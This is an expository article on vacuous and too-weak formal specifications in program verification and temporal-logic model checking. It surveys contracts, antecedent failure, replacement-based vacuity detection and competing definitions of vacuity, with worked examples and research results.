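# Vacuous and underspecified formal specifications, and how to detect them

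## What a formal specification claims, and how it can claim too little

A formal specification states in mathematical language how a system, such as a sorting routine, a processor or a network protocol, may behave. Formal verification is the attempt to prove that the system never behaves in any other way. Testing checks only some inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them. Engineers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack this way, with great effort. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that verifying the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 kernel, as it stood in 2009, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

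A correctness proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Gotshalks's university lecture slides, *Design by Contract*, give the example of a program that prints "Hello world", which is neither correct nor incorrect until someone states what it should do. If that statement is loose, many programs meet it, including wrong ones, and a proof that one of them does is worth little. This problem is as old as verification, but it matters more now that language models write proofs and, increasingly, specifications. Kleppmann argued that once proving is automatic, the hard part will be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about.

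### Contracts and deductive verifiers

The specification for a single function is usually a contract. Its precondition, P, describes the allowed inputs, and its postcondition, Q, describes the correct outputs for those inputs. A deductive verifier tries to prove that code meets its contract for every allowed input. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in deductive verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. In both, the programmer writes the precondition after the keyword "requires" and the postcondition after "ensures".

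In an example from Dafny's introductory guide, a function takes two integers x and y and returns their sum as "more" and their difference x − y as "less". The postcondition is less < x < more. Dafny correctly rejects this, since with x = 10 and y = −3, "more" is 7 and "less" is 13. Once the programmer adds the precondition 0 < y, the proof succeeds. The code has not changed, but the specification no longer covers zero or negative y, and callers must make sure that y is positive.

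A verifier accepts code when it reports no error. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states that acceptance certifies that the code satisfies the contract in the same file, and that no step in the process compares the contract with what its author wanted.

The standard notation for what the verifier proves is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, where C is the program. It holds if, for every input that satisfies P and on which C terminates, the output satisfies Q. Written out, with x for the input and y for the output:

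for all x and y: if P(x), and C halts on x with output y, then Q(x, y).

A program C satisfies its contract no matter what it does if the precondition P is always false or the postcondition Q is always true. If P is always false, no input satisfies it, so there is no input on which C could violate the contract. If Q is always true, any output is acceptable. Gotshalks compares the two cases to job offers. An employee whose contract has a false precondition never has to start work, because the conditions for starting are never met. An employee whose contract has a true postcondition can do anything, as long as the work gets finished.

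Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the triple (with braces around the program instead of the conditions) and two "rules of consequence". If a program provably guarantees a postcondition Q, it also guarantees anything that Q implies. If a precondition P is enough for the program to work, so is any condition that implies P. A proved contract therefore remains true however much its postcondition is weakened or its precondition strengthened, even when it ends up requiring nothing of the program.

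Hoare's own example shows how easily a contract leaves something out. His program divides x by y by repeated subtraction. For 17 and 5, it subtracts 5 three times and stops with quotient q = 3 and remainder r = 2. The contract has no precondition, and its postcondition is that r is less than y and x = r + y × q. If y = 0, the loop never ends, yet the program still meets the contract, which covers only runs that terminate. Hoare noted this gap and called the condition necessary but not sufficient for correctness. The contract also allows a program to overwrite its inputs, so a program that sets x, q and r to 0 and y to 1 meets it without dividing anything. Dafny prevents both problems by treating input parameters as read-only and proving termination, except in loops that the programmer has specially marked. Even with an always-true postcondition, it therefore rejects a program that might run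 forever, unless the precondition is always false.

### Model checkers and temporal formulas

Contracts suit programs that take an input, compute and stop. A traffic controller or a memory bus is supposed to keep running, so its specification has to describe behavior over time. The usual tool for checking such a specification is a model checker, a program that decides whether every run of a modeled system satisfies a formula. In *Model Checking*, their essay for the 2007 Turing Award, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis describe its parts: a language for formulas, a graph of the system's states and the possible steps between them, and an exhaustive search of that graph.

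The formulas come from temporal logic. In the version called CTL, each operator is a pair of letters. The first letter is A, for "along every possible future", or E, for "along at least one". The second is G for "always", F for "at some point" or X for "at the next step". So AG p means that p holds in every state the system can reach, AX p means that p holds in every state that can come immediately next, and EF p means that the system can get to a state where p holds, though it need not. "Every request is acknowledged at the next step" becomes

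AG(request → AX ack).

The arrow is "if … then", and an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false.

For example, a device might have three states: idle, waiting (where "request" is true) and served (where "ack" is true). It can stay idle or move to waiting. Waiting always leads to served, and served always leads back to idle. The formula holds because waiting is the only state with a request and served is the only state that can follow it. If the device can also drop a request and step from waiting straight back to idle, the formula fails, and the model checker prints a counterexample, a run that breaks the formula: idle, waiting, idle.

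Small changes to the formula or the device can make that failure disappear. If EF replaces AX, the device that drops requests passes, because an acknowledgment is still possible from the waiting state. The original formula also passes if the step from idle to waiting is removed from the device. No request can then occur, so the "if" part is false in every reachable state, and the formula holds of a device that never acknowledges anything. Hardware engineers call this antecedent failure, and it was the first kind of vacuity they built tools to detect. Even for the working device, the original formula is incomplete, because it would also accept a device that answers each request on time but sends stray acknowledgments too.

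### Vacuous, too weak, or about the wrong thing

The devices above illustrate two different faults, which are easier to separate in an example with few enough outputs to count. A function should return the maximum of a list, and the author is choosing its postcondition. The input is [5, 3, 7], and the output r is a whole number from 0 to 9.

| Postcondition | Outputs allowed for [5, 3, 7] | A program that meets it |
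|---|---|---|
| r ≥ 0 | all ten | always return 0 |
| r is at least every element | 7, 8, 9 | always return 9 |
| r is in the list | 3, 5, 7 | return the first element |
| r is at least every element and is in the list | 7 | return the maximum |

A specification is vacuous if the system satisfies it for a trivial reason, so that some or all of it has no effect. "r ≥ 0" is vacuous here because it excludes none of the ten possible outputs. A specification is too weak if it allows behavior that its author meant to forbid. "r is at least every element" is too weak but not vacuous. It excludes seven of the ten outputs, but a program that ignores its input and always returns 9 satisfies it for every list of such numbers.

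The two faults overlap. A contract with an always-true postcondition is vacuous and, unless its author really had no requirements, also too weak. But a contract can have an idle clause without being too weak. Adding "r ≥ 0" to the last row of the table, for example, gives a contract that still allows exactly the right output. Whether a clause is idle can depend on the type of the output. If r could be any integer, "r ≥ 0" would rule out −1 and so would not be idle. Dafny's guide has this case in a function that should compute an absolute value. If the only postcondition is that the result is at least 0, Dafny accepts code that returns 0 for every input.

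A precondition can also make a specification too weak. Suppose the author keeps the full postcondition from the last row but adds the precondition that the list is in descending order. A program that returns the first element now verifies. It returns 5 on [5, 3, 7], but this does not violate the contract because [5, 3, 7] is no longer an allowed input. A reader who looks only at the postcondition will find nothing wrong with it. The contract does still need the precondition that the list is nonempty. No output could be "in the list" if the list were empty, so without this precondition no program that always terminates can meet the contract.

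Weak contracts in practice tend to look sound. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, reports one that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the common elements of two arrays. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it for any two arrays, because the contract doesn't require any common element to appear in the result. Wang and colleagues describe a similar contract for a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. It fixed the length of the result but didn't require the result to come from the collection, so for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3] it would accept [9]. Every clause in both contracts is true of the intended function and excludes some outputs, but each contract is missing a clause, which is harder to notice than a wrong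 one.

A specification can also be precise but describe the wrong behavior. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader expects [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single copy of each number. Another expects [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number gone. Either reading can become an exact postcondition that code provably meets, even if the user wanted the other. Analyzing the formula alone can't reveal the mismatch, because the formula has no internal defect. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness, and that automatic checks can only serve as proxies for the user's judgment.

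The postcondition that Lahiri offers to settle the ambiguity shows how these faults mix. It requires that each element of the result occur exactly once in the input, and that each element occurring exactly once in the input appear in the result. This rules out [1, 2, 3, 4], but it accepts [4, 3, 1], which may be fine, and [1, 1, 3, 4], which is surely an odd result for a function that removes duplicates.

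### Why a successful proof does not reveal weakness

Let B be the set of behaviors the program has, and S the set the specification allows. Verification checks whether B lies inside S. If S is too small, some behavior in B may fall outside it, and a model checker will print that behavior as a counterexample. An engineer can then read the run, see that the system did nothing wrong, and correct the specification. Clarke and colleagues report that some people use model checking just for its counterexamples. If S is too large, B still lies inside it, so the tool prints no counterexample, just as when a correct program is checked against a faithful specification. Some of the extra behaviors in S are ones this program doesn't have, and the rest are bugs it does have.

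Wang and colleagues took contracts that verified code already met and that were provably equivalent to a trusted reference, changed either the precondition or the postcondition of each, and reran Verus on the unchanged code. Verification failed in 691 of 948 attempts to strengthen a postcondition, and in 729 of 845 attempts to widen a precondition so that the code had to handle more inputs. Both changes ask more of the code. When a change asks less, Hoare's rules of consequence guarantee that the triple stays true, so an author who drops a requirement by accident cannot expect an error message.

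A specification that forbids too much can also go unnoticed if the program never does the forbidden thing. For example, a contract might require sorted output that nobody asked for, and the code happens to sort. A failed proof is also less informative than a counterexample. Dafny's guide warns that an error may mean that the code and specification disagree, or only that the tool could not find the proof, and that telling these apart can be difficult.

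Verifying the rest of a program sometimes exposes a weak contract. When Dafny verifies a function that calls another, it uses only the called function's contract and ignores its code. If the contract for absolute value guarantees only that the result is at least 0, a caller that needs the absolute value of 3 to be 3 will fail to verify, and the programmer will go back and strengthen the contract. This is a useful safeguard inside a large verified program, but it works only if some verified caller needs the missing guarantee. The outermost functions, whose contracts state what the whole program is for, have no verified callers, so the safeguard doesn't cover them.

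### "Sound" and "complete"

Many papers use the words "sound" and "complete" for these faults, but they disagree about which is which. For Lahiri, a specification is sound if it does not reject valid implementations and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a set of programming tasks for testing language models, calls a specification sound if it admits only correct programs and complete if it admits all of them. Wang and colleagues follow the same convention. So the postcondition "r is at least every element" is sound but incomplete by Lahiri's definitions, and complete but unsound by the other convention. Sifakis, in his part of the Turing Award essay, gives "sound" a third meaning, that at least one system could satisfy the requirements, and adds that there is no consensus on what completeness means.

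A specification is too weak if it allows behavior that its author meant to forbid, too strong if it forbids behavior that its author meant to allow, and faithful if it does neither. These terms apply to the contract as a whole, which matters because a more demanding precondition makes the contract weaker. Ye and colleagues give the example of a function that removes the element at position k from an array, counting from 0. The right precondition is that k is less than the length of the array. If the author instead requires k to be less than the length minus one, the contract is too weak, because it leaves the removal of the last element unconstrained. If the author requires only that k be less than the length plus one, the contract is too strong, because for an array of five elements the code must also give a correct result for position 5, where there is nothing to remove.

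## Detecting vacuity by replacing parts of a formula

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) credits the term "antecedent failure" to Beatty and Bryant, who verified a microprocessor in the early 1990s. The antecedent is the "if" part of a formula, such as request in AG(request → AX ack). An engineer can test for antecedent failure by running the model checker on EF request, which is true if the device can ever reach a state with a request. If it can't, the original formula is true only because there are no requests, and its proof doesn't show that the device would acknowledge one.

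Chip designers still run this test. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write assertions, which are formulas about a circuit's signals, for four open-source chip components. JasperGold, a commercial model checker, checked each assertion and also tested a "cover property" by searching for a run that makes the assertion's "if" part true. A proof counted only if this search succeeded.

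### The same requirement without the arrow

The cover test depends on how the author happened to write the formula. AG(¬request ∨ AX ack) has the same meaning as the original: in every state, either there is no request or an acknowledgment comes next. But it contains no arrow, and so no "if" part to search for. A tool could put an arrow back in, but there are two ways of doing so. One gives the original formula, and the other gives

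AG(EX ¬ack → ¬request).

In words, whenever the next step might lack an acknowledgment, there is no request now. Suppose the device stays idle forever, with no requests or acknowledgments. The new "if" part is then always true, so the cover test succeeds and the engineer sees no warning, even though the formula still means the same thing and the device is as useless as before.

Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, gave a definition that does not mention implication at all. Their *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001) extended a conference paper of 1997. It works with subformulas, the parts of a formula that are formulas themselves. In AG(request → AX ack) these include "request", "ack" and "AX ack". Write φ for the whole formula, ψ for one of its subformulas, and φ[ψ ← χ] for the result of putting another formula χ in the place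 of ψ. Then:

- ψ **affects** φ in a model M if, for some χ, the formulas φ and φ[ψ ← χ] have different truth values in M.
- φ is **vacuous** in M if at least one of its subformulas does not affect it in M.

If the device never receives a request, "ack" does not affect AG(request → AX ack), because the formula stays true whatever replaces "ack". The definition is relative to a model, so the same formula can be vacuous for one device and not for another, and reading the formula by itself is not enough to find the fault.

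### Polarity, or why "true" and "false" are enough

The definition does not by itself give a procedure, because there are infinitely many formulas χ to try. Beer and colleagues showed that trying a single replacement is enough to check each subformula. Their argument compares the strength of formulas.

One formula is stronger than another if the second is true wherever the first is. The constant "false" is the strongest formula, since it is true nowhere, and the constant "true" is the weakest. Most operators preserve strength. If p becomes stronger, then p ∧ q, p ∨ q, AX p, AG p and EF p become stronger or stay equivalent. Negation reverses strength, so ¬p becomes weaker as p becomes stronger. The "if" part of an implication also reverses strength, because a → b means ¬a ∨ b.

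A subformula's polarity depends on the number of reversals between it and the top of the formula. It is positive if that number is even, including zero, and negative if it is odd. In AG(request → AX ack), "ack" is under no reversals, so it is positive, and "request" is under one, so it is negative. The polarities are the same in the other ways of writing the requirement. For example, in AG(EX ¬ack → ¬request), "ack" is under two reversals, because it is negated and inside the "if" part, and "request" is under one negation.

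Suppose φ is true in M and ψ has positive polarity. Replacing ψ with "false" gives the strongest formula of any replacement.

- If φ[ψ ← false] is true in M, every other φ[ψ ← χ] is true as well, because each is weaker or equally strong. No replacement changes the truth value, so ψ does not affect φ.
- If φ[ψ ← false] is false in M, then "false" is itself a replacement that changes the truth value, so ψ affects φ.

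If ψ has negative polarity, the same argument works with "true" in place of "false". The argument assumes that ψ occurs only once. A signal that appears both under a negation and outside it has no single polarity, so testing it requires more than one constant.

### Running the check by hand

The number of subformulas to test is smaller than it looks. Whatever an engineer puts in the place of "ack", the effect is to change "AX ack" into something else. If no change to "AX ack" matters, no change to "ack" can matter either, so testing the smaller part covers the larger one. Beer and colleagues let the user pick a set S of subformulas of interest, and wrote min(S) for those members of S that contain no other member. The procedure is:

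1. Check φ. If it fails, print the counterexample and stop.
2. For each ψ in min(S), replace ψ with "false" if its polarity is positive and with "true" if it is negative, and check the new formula.
3. If any of the new formulas is true, report that φ is vacuous and name the subformula that does no work.

This takes |min(S)| + 1 runs of the model checker, one for φ and one for each member of min(S). If S contains every subformula of AG(request → AX ack), min(S) consists of "request" and "ack", so the model checker runs three times.

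The device that stays in its idle state because the step from idle to waiting is missing satisfies the original formula, since no request occurs. Replacing "ack" with false gives AG(request → AX false). "AX false" is true only in a state that has no next state, and this device always has one, so the new formula means that no request ever occurs. This is true of the device, so the original formula is vacuous, and "ack" does not affect its truth. Replacing "request" with true gives AG(true → AX ack), or simply AG AX ack, which requires an acknowledgment at every step after the first. This is false because the device never sends one.

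This result is easier to interpret alongside the results for two other devices. The working device goes from idle to waiting to served and can also stay idle. The stuck device takes the same steps, but a wiring fault keeps its acknowledgment signal on in every state.

| Device | AG(request → AX ack) | "ack" replaced by "false" | "request" replaced by "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | true | false | false |
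| never receives a request | true | true | false |
| acknowledgment stuck on | true | false | true |

For the formula as written, the middle column of results gives the same information as the cover test, because AG(request → AX false) is true exactly when the device cannot reach a request. The last column adds information about the stuck device, which does receive requests and so passes the cover test. The formula is still true of this device when "request" is replaced by "true", which means that the device acknowledges whether or not it has received a request.

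Beer and colleagues used an "until" formula to show how far vacuity goes beyond antecedent failure. CTL's A[p U q] means that on every possible future q becomes true at some point, and that p is true at every step before then. Consider

AG(request → A[busy U ack]),

which requires the device to signal that it is busy from the moment of a request until the acknowledgment. Suppose that requests do arrive, and that the device acknowledges each one in the same step. There is then no stretch of time between request and acknowledgment in which "busy" would have to be true. "Busy" has positive polarity, so the test replaces it with "false". A[false U ack] can be true only where "ack" is true already, so the new formula amounts to AG(request → ack), and it is true of this device. The original formula is vacuous, and the busy signal could be disconnected without anyone learning of it from the proof.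 An engineer who gets this report would want to know why the acknowledgment comes so early. Perhaps the design really is that fast, or perhaps someone left a delay out of the model.

### What Kupferman and Vardi added

The 1997 method was narrower. It applied only to part of ACTL, the set of CTL formulas that quantify only over all possible futures. It also tested only one subformula per formula, the smallest it classed as interesting. In AG(request → AX ack), that subformula is "ack", so the method would miss the fault in the stuck device.

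Kupferman and Vardi removed both restrictions, first in 1999 and then in a journal version, *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003). Their method covers CTL*, a larger logic that contains CTL and lets its operators combine more freely, and it asks whether every subformula affects the result. They also bounded the cost. If checking a formula of length n in the model M takes time C_M(n), then looking for vacuity in φ takes time on the order of

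C_M(|φ|) · |φ|,

where |φ| is the length of φ. There are at most |φ| subformulas to replace, and no replacement makes the formula longer. For a formula with twenty symbols, the worst case is therefore about twenty times the work of an ordinary check. These results still serve as a foundation. *LASA* (2025), which describes a system that generates security properties for chips with a language model, takes both its definition of vacuity and this bound from Kupferman and Vardi.

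### Interesting witnesses

Kupferman and Vardi observed that most model checkers give the engineer no execution of the system to study when a formula passes. A vacuity check provides such executions if the formula is nonvacuous, because the formula then fails after each replacement, and each failure produces a counterexample.

For the working device, replacing "ack" with "false" gives a formula that fails, and the model checker prints the run idle, waiting, served. This run is a counterexample only to the altered formula. The original formula is true of every run of the device, and it is true of this one because a request occurs and an acknowledgment follows. Beer and colleagues called such a run an interesting witness. Kupferman and Vardi give the example of AG(req → AF grant), which requires that every request eventually lead to a grant. An interesting witness for this formula is a run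 that satisfies it and contains a request.

Replacing "request" with "true" gives a different witness for the working device, the run that goes from idle to idle with no request and no acknowledgment. This run is less interesting, but it confirms that the device can go without sending an acknowledgment.

A witness is useful because it shows parts of the system that the formula doesn't mention. An engineer reading the run that contains a request might notice that the data lines still carry the previous transfer when the acknowledgment arrives. Checking the formula could not have exposed the stale data, because the formula is only about "request" and "ack". The engineer can then fix the device and write a formula about the data lines.

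For some formulas, a single run cannot serve as a witness. For example, AG EF idle means that the device can always return to idle. To show that this fails, a tool must exhibit a state from which no continuation leads to idle, but a single run shows only one continuation. Kupferman and Vardi therefore also studied when a single run is enough.

IBM was using both tools in the 1990s. Beer and colleagues reported that in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, typically 20% of the formulas were trivially valid. They wrote that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the model of the design's inputs). Reading the interesting witness exposed a problem in about 10% of the remaining formulas. At these rates, 100 passing formulas would include 20 vacuous ones and another 8 whose witnesses reveal a mistake.

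These are round figures from one company's practice, and they describe the stage when errors are most common. A mature design, or a specification that other people have used for a year, should have fewer errors. The 10% also depends on the reader, because the tool picks the run but a person has to recognize that something in it is wrong.

### How much a thorough check costs and finds

In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002), Purandare and Somenzi measured whether testing every subformula was practical and whether the extra reports were useful, which Kupferman and Vardi's bound had not settled. They replaced every leaf of each formula (a part with no smaller formula inside it) and compared the results with those of IBM's narrower method from 1997.

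Purandare and Somenzi's algorithm avoids most of the repeated work. A CTL model checker evaluates a formula from the inside out, computing for each part the set of states in which it is true. Their algorithm computes these sets for the original formula and all its replacements in one pass. Because polarity determines in advance which of two sets contains the other, the algorithm can use a set it has already computed as the starting point for computing the next. When two replacements lead to the same set, it drops one of them.

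The experiments covered 588 formulas for 88 models. In most cases the thorough check took about as long as checking the formula alone, and occasionally it was faster. Testing the replacements one after another was clearly slower. The bound of |φ| times the work is correct but was far too pessimistic in these experiments.

The yield was higher than that of the narrow method:

| | Thorough check | Narrow method of 1997 |
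|---|---|---|
| Formulas it could handle | 588 | 411 |
| Formulas that passed vacuously | 100 | 34 |
| Models with at least one such formula | 35 | 8 |

Of the 588 formulas, 470 passed, and about one in five of those was vacuous. This is close to IBM's figure, but the two are hard to compare because Purandare and Somenzi used existing example models and a wider definition of vacuity.

One of those models, a floating-point multiplier that takes three clock cycles per operation, shows what the narrow method misses. Most of its formulas have the form AG(p → AX AX AX q), which means that whenever p is true, q is true three steps later. The narrow method replaces q with "false". The altered formula fails because p does occur, so the method reports nothing. The thorough check also tested another of the multiplier's formulas, which requires a valid result whenever an operation starts with two valid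 inputs. "Valid" here excludes denormals, which are numbers too close to zero for this multiplier to support. Of 24 replacements in this formula, 20 left it true. Purandare and Somenzi looked for the reasons and found that the model never set one of the multiplier's inputs and that an overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent. They also found that the output was valid whatever the inputs were, so dropping the "if" part would have made the formula stronger and kept it true.

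Sometimes the check finds no bug but leads to a new requirement. One circuit in the collection tracks the smallest and largest numbers in a stream. By replacing parts of one of its formulas, Purandare and Somenzi found that if the top bit of the minimum is 1 and the top bit of the maximum is 0, the circuit must be in its reset state. Nobody had written this down, and the author could add it to the specification.

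Other reports are not useful. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard exercise about shared resources, neighbors at a round table share chopsticks, and no two may hold the same one at once. An author might write this rule in terms of whether each philosopher holds the left chopstick, the right one, both or neither. If the model stores each philosopher's state as two bits, one per chopstick, a formula about the bits expresses the rule more briefly. The thorough check reports that parts of the longer formula are unnecessary, but the two formulas are equivalent, so rewriting the longer one would not improve the specification.

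Purandare and Somenzi judged that most vacuous passes led to better verification. They supported this with case studies rather than a count of the bugs found. The number of altered formulas that were true is a poor substitute for that count, because a single cause can make many replacements succeed at once, as in the multiplier. Altogether, 547 of their 2,880 altered formulas were true, but 197 of those came from just two of the 88 models.

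*Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) noted that engineers did not regard every vacuity found in real projects as a problem. It also noted that some definitions were slow to check, so a user might wait a long time for results of no interest. Ben-David was one of the IBM researchers who had said that trivial validity always pointed to a real problem, but their check looked for far less than later ones did. The 2015 paper returned to a narrow notion, temporal antecedent failure, which extends antecedent failure to conditions that unfold over several steps, such as a request followed by data. The paper reports that, in the team's experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem, and that detecting it added almost nothing to the run time.

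Some current tools leave the choice to the user. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of the manual for its blockchain program verifier, describes a basic mode that checks for vacuity and trivial invariants, and an advanced mode with more checks. The manual recommends starting with the basic mode because the advanced mode flags some correct rules.

### Weak formulas that pass

A formula can pass the replacement check and still be too weak. Suppose the working device sometimes sends a stray acknowledgment from idle, which AG(request → AX ack) permits. Replacing "ack" with "false" makes the formula false, since requests occur, and replacing "request" with "true" also makes it false, since the device can stay idle and silent. Both parts affect whether the formula is true, so it is not vacuous. The author forgot a second formula that forbids acknowledgments without a request, and the check can't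 detect this omission because it only replaces parts of existing formulas. The contract for common elements that Lahiri reported has the same kind of gap.

Replacement can miss even a formula that excludes nothing. Suppose a circuit has a counter that cannot hold negative numbers, and the specification is AG(count ≥ 0). No such counter could violate it. But the only part to replace is "count ≥ 0", and replacing it with "false" gives AG false, which fails in every model. By Beer and colleagues' definition, "count ≥ 0" therefore affects the formula, so the formula is not vacuous. A less extreme replacement, such as "count ≥ 1", might have shown that the specification could be stronger. Purandare and Somenzi similarly complained that the narrow method's drastic changes had only a slight chance of detecting smaller flaws. They suggested strengthening the operators as well as the leaves, for example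 by trying AF ("inevitably") where the author had written EF ("possibly").

Researchers who use language models to write hardware assertions have therefore added other tests. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues credited an assertion with finding a planted bug only if it also failed on the circuit containing that bug. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) treats vacuity as only one way an assertion can be weak, and looks for the others by changing the circuit instead of the formula.

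## Competing definitions of vacuity

The replacement check uses polarity to choose between "true" and "false", but a subformula that occurs more than once may have no single polarity. Much of the work on this problem uses linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe one run at a time and so drop the letters A and E. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. For example,

p → X p

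means that if p is true now, it is also true at the next step. The first p is negative and the second is positive. Replacing both with "true" gives true → X true, and replacing both with "false" gives false → X false. Both results are true of every system, so neither constant can ever show that p matters.

Engineers regularly run into such formulas. Flaisher, who wrote the master's thesis *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* while working at Intel, points out that industrial specification languages include operators such as exclusive-or, under which even a single occurrence has both polarities.

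Testing each occurrence of a subformula separately can give a different result from testing the subformula as a whole. G(p → p) is true in every system. Yet replacing only the first p with true gives G p, and replacing only the second with false gives G ¬p. Both may be false, so each occurrence appears to matter. In p ∧ G(q → p), the second p has no effect in a system where q is never true, but testing p as a whole misses this because the first p does matter. Flaisher therefore recommends running both tests.

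### What the replacement can be

In 2003, Armoni, Flaisher and colleagues expressed "ψ does not affect φ" with a variable:

∀x. φ[ψ ← x]

In words, φ stays true whatever x is. The result depends on what x can be, and Flaisher compares three possibilities:

- In formula vacuity, x is any formula of the logic. This is the definition of Beer and colleagues.
- In structure vacuity, x is any set of the system's states, and it is true whenever the system is in one of them.
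- In trace vacuity, x is any set of moments in a run, so it can be true on one visit to a state and false on the next.

If ψ has a single polarity, all three readings agree with the simple replacement test. They disagree about p → X p in a device with one state, where p is true and the only step leads back to the same state. Under the structure reading, x is either always true or always false, and x → X x holds in both cases. The formula reading gives the same result, because the future is identical from every moment and so each LTL formula is either always true or always false. Under the trace reading, x can be true at first and false afterward, which makes x → X x false. So p affects the formula only under the trace reading.

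Now add a second signal, q, which is true at the first step and false from then on. The formula does not mention q, and p behaves as before, but two of the answers change:

| Does p affect p → X p? | One-state device | Same device with q added |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing p with "true" or "false" | no | no |
| Structure | no | yes |
| Formula | no | yes |
| Trace | yes | yes |

The formula reading changes because q is now available as a replacement, and q → X q is false. The structure reading changes because the device now has two states, and x can be true in only the first.

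This sensitivity to irrelevant signals is Flaisher's main argument for the trace reading. Formula vacuity also depends on which operators the logic has. Adding an operator for "at the previous step" can make a vacuous formula nonvacuous, even if the formula and the system stay the same, because the new operator can pick out moments that the old ones could not.

The trace reading also takes little computation to check. The tool adds a signal x that can take either value at every step, replaces ψ with x and runs the model checker once. In the one-state device, the checker would find the run where x is true and then false. Testing every subformula multiplies the work by at most about the length of the formula, as in Kupferman and Vardi's bound. Structure vacuity is co-NP-complete in the size of the model, so checking it is impractical for large systems. Flaisher had no procedure for formula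 vacuity with mixed polarity.

The trace reading reports fewer cases of vacuity. Any subformula that is idle under it is also idle under the other two readings, but not the other way around. In the one-state device, p is always true, so the "if" part of p → X p is unnecessary. Testing each occurrence of p separately detects this, because replacing the first p with "true" leaves X p, which holds. Applying the trace test to p as a whole does not detect it.

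### Equivalent models should get the same answer

The trace reading has its own difficulty with CTL, where a formula can compare several possible futures. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik used the formula

AX p ∨ AX ¬p,

which means that p is either true in every possible next state or false in every one. In the one-state device there is only one possible next state, so the formula stays true whatever replaces p, and the trace reading counts it as vacuous. Now draw the same device with two identical copies of its state, each with a step to both copies. Its behavior is the same, but x can be true in one copy and false in the other, which makes AX x ∨ AX ¬x false. The formula is no longer vacuous, even though only the drawing has changed.

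The two drawings are bisimilar, meaning each can match every step of the other, state by state, with the same signals. Bisimilar models satisfy the same CTL formulas. Gurfinkel and Chechik therefore called φ vacuous in ψ only if, under the structure reading, ∀x. φ[ψ ← x] holds in the model and in every model bisimilar to it. This definition, called robust or bisimulation vacuity, gives bisimilar models the same result by construction. For LTL, it coincides with trace vacuity.

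For a formula whose only signal is p, checking whether p is idle in the one-state device is equivalent to checking whether the formula has the same truth value in every possible system. Deciding robust vacuity is EXPTIME-complete for CTL, so the worst case takes time exponential in the length of the formula. But if ψ occurs only under "along every possible future", as is often the case in practical requirements, it is still enough to add a free signal x and run the model checker once.

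Robust vacuity also matters when engineers check a simplified model that allows every behavior of the real system and some extra ones. Gurfinkel and Chechik proved that if a formula with only "every future" operators is vacuous in the simplified model, it is also vacuous in the real one. The converse is false, because the simplified model might allow a request that the real device never receives, and checking that model would miss the vacuity in the real one.

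### Patterns that span several steps

Hardware engineers often describe a sequence of events with a regular expression, a pattern for a stretch of a run. In the notation of Bustan, Flaisher and colleagues (2005), in *Regular Vacuity*, "e triggers θ" means that whenever a stretch matches the pattern e, θ is true right after it. The formula

G((req · true · true) triggers ack)

requires an acknowledgment exactly three cycles after each request, since "true" matches any step. A device with its acknowledgment stuck on satisfies the formula without paying attention to requests or timing. To detect this, a tool has to replace the whole pattern, which has a start and an end, and a variable that is true or false at single moments cannot stand in for it. Bustan and colleagues used a variable y that ranges over sets of intervals.

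There are far more intervals than moments. Ten moments give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 choices for x, but they form 55 intervals, counting those of zero length, which give 2⁵⁵ choices for y, or about 36 quadrillion. The algorithm for regular vacuity does not try these one by one, but it still needs memory exponential in the length of the formula, while ordinary model checking in this logic needs only a polynomial amount. Bustan and colleagues also proved a lower bound (NEXPTIME-hardness) and concluded that the exponential overhead seems inevitable.

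Other checks take less computation. If a pattern occurs only in front of "triggers", it can be replaced with a pattern that matches every interval, which reduces the check to ordinary model checking. Flaisher found few industrial formulas in which a pattern had mixed polarity. Another check considers only intervals of the same length as the original pattern, and it finds more vacuity. Suppose that a · b · c triggers θ, and that θ is false for the first three steps and true from then on. The pattern's length makes the formula hold whatever a, b and c are. Only the restricted check reports this, because the general check also considers shorter intervals, which would make the formula false.

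### Vacuity without a system

All these definitions need a model to check the formula against. In property-based design, engineers write the specification first, and a program may even generate the system from it. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, published in 2008, therefore defined vacuity for the specification alone. An LTL formula φ is inherently vacuous if, for some subformula ψ,

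φ ≡ ∀x. φ[ψ ← x],

where ≡ means that exactly the same systems satisfy both sides. The specification is then equivalent to a version of itself in which ψ does no work.

One of their examples is a beginner's attempt to write "once the error signal is on, it stays on":

G(error → (error U error)).

"U" is again "until". "error U error" is true if error is true now and false otherwise, because "until" requires its left side to hold until its right side does. So "error U error" means the same as "error", and G(error → (error U error)) reduces to G(error → error). To test whether "error" affects the formula, a tool replaces it with x and looks for a run that satisfies the original formula but not G(x → (x U x)). No such run exists, because the second formula is true of every run. The specification is therefore inherently vacuous, and it accepts a system that turns its error signal off after one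 step. The intended specification was probably G(error → X error), which is not inherently vacuous.

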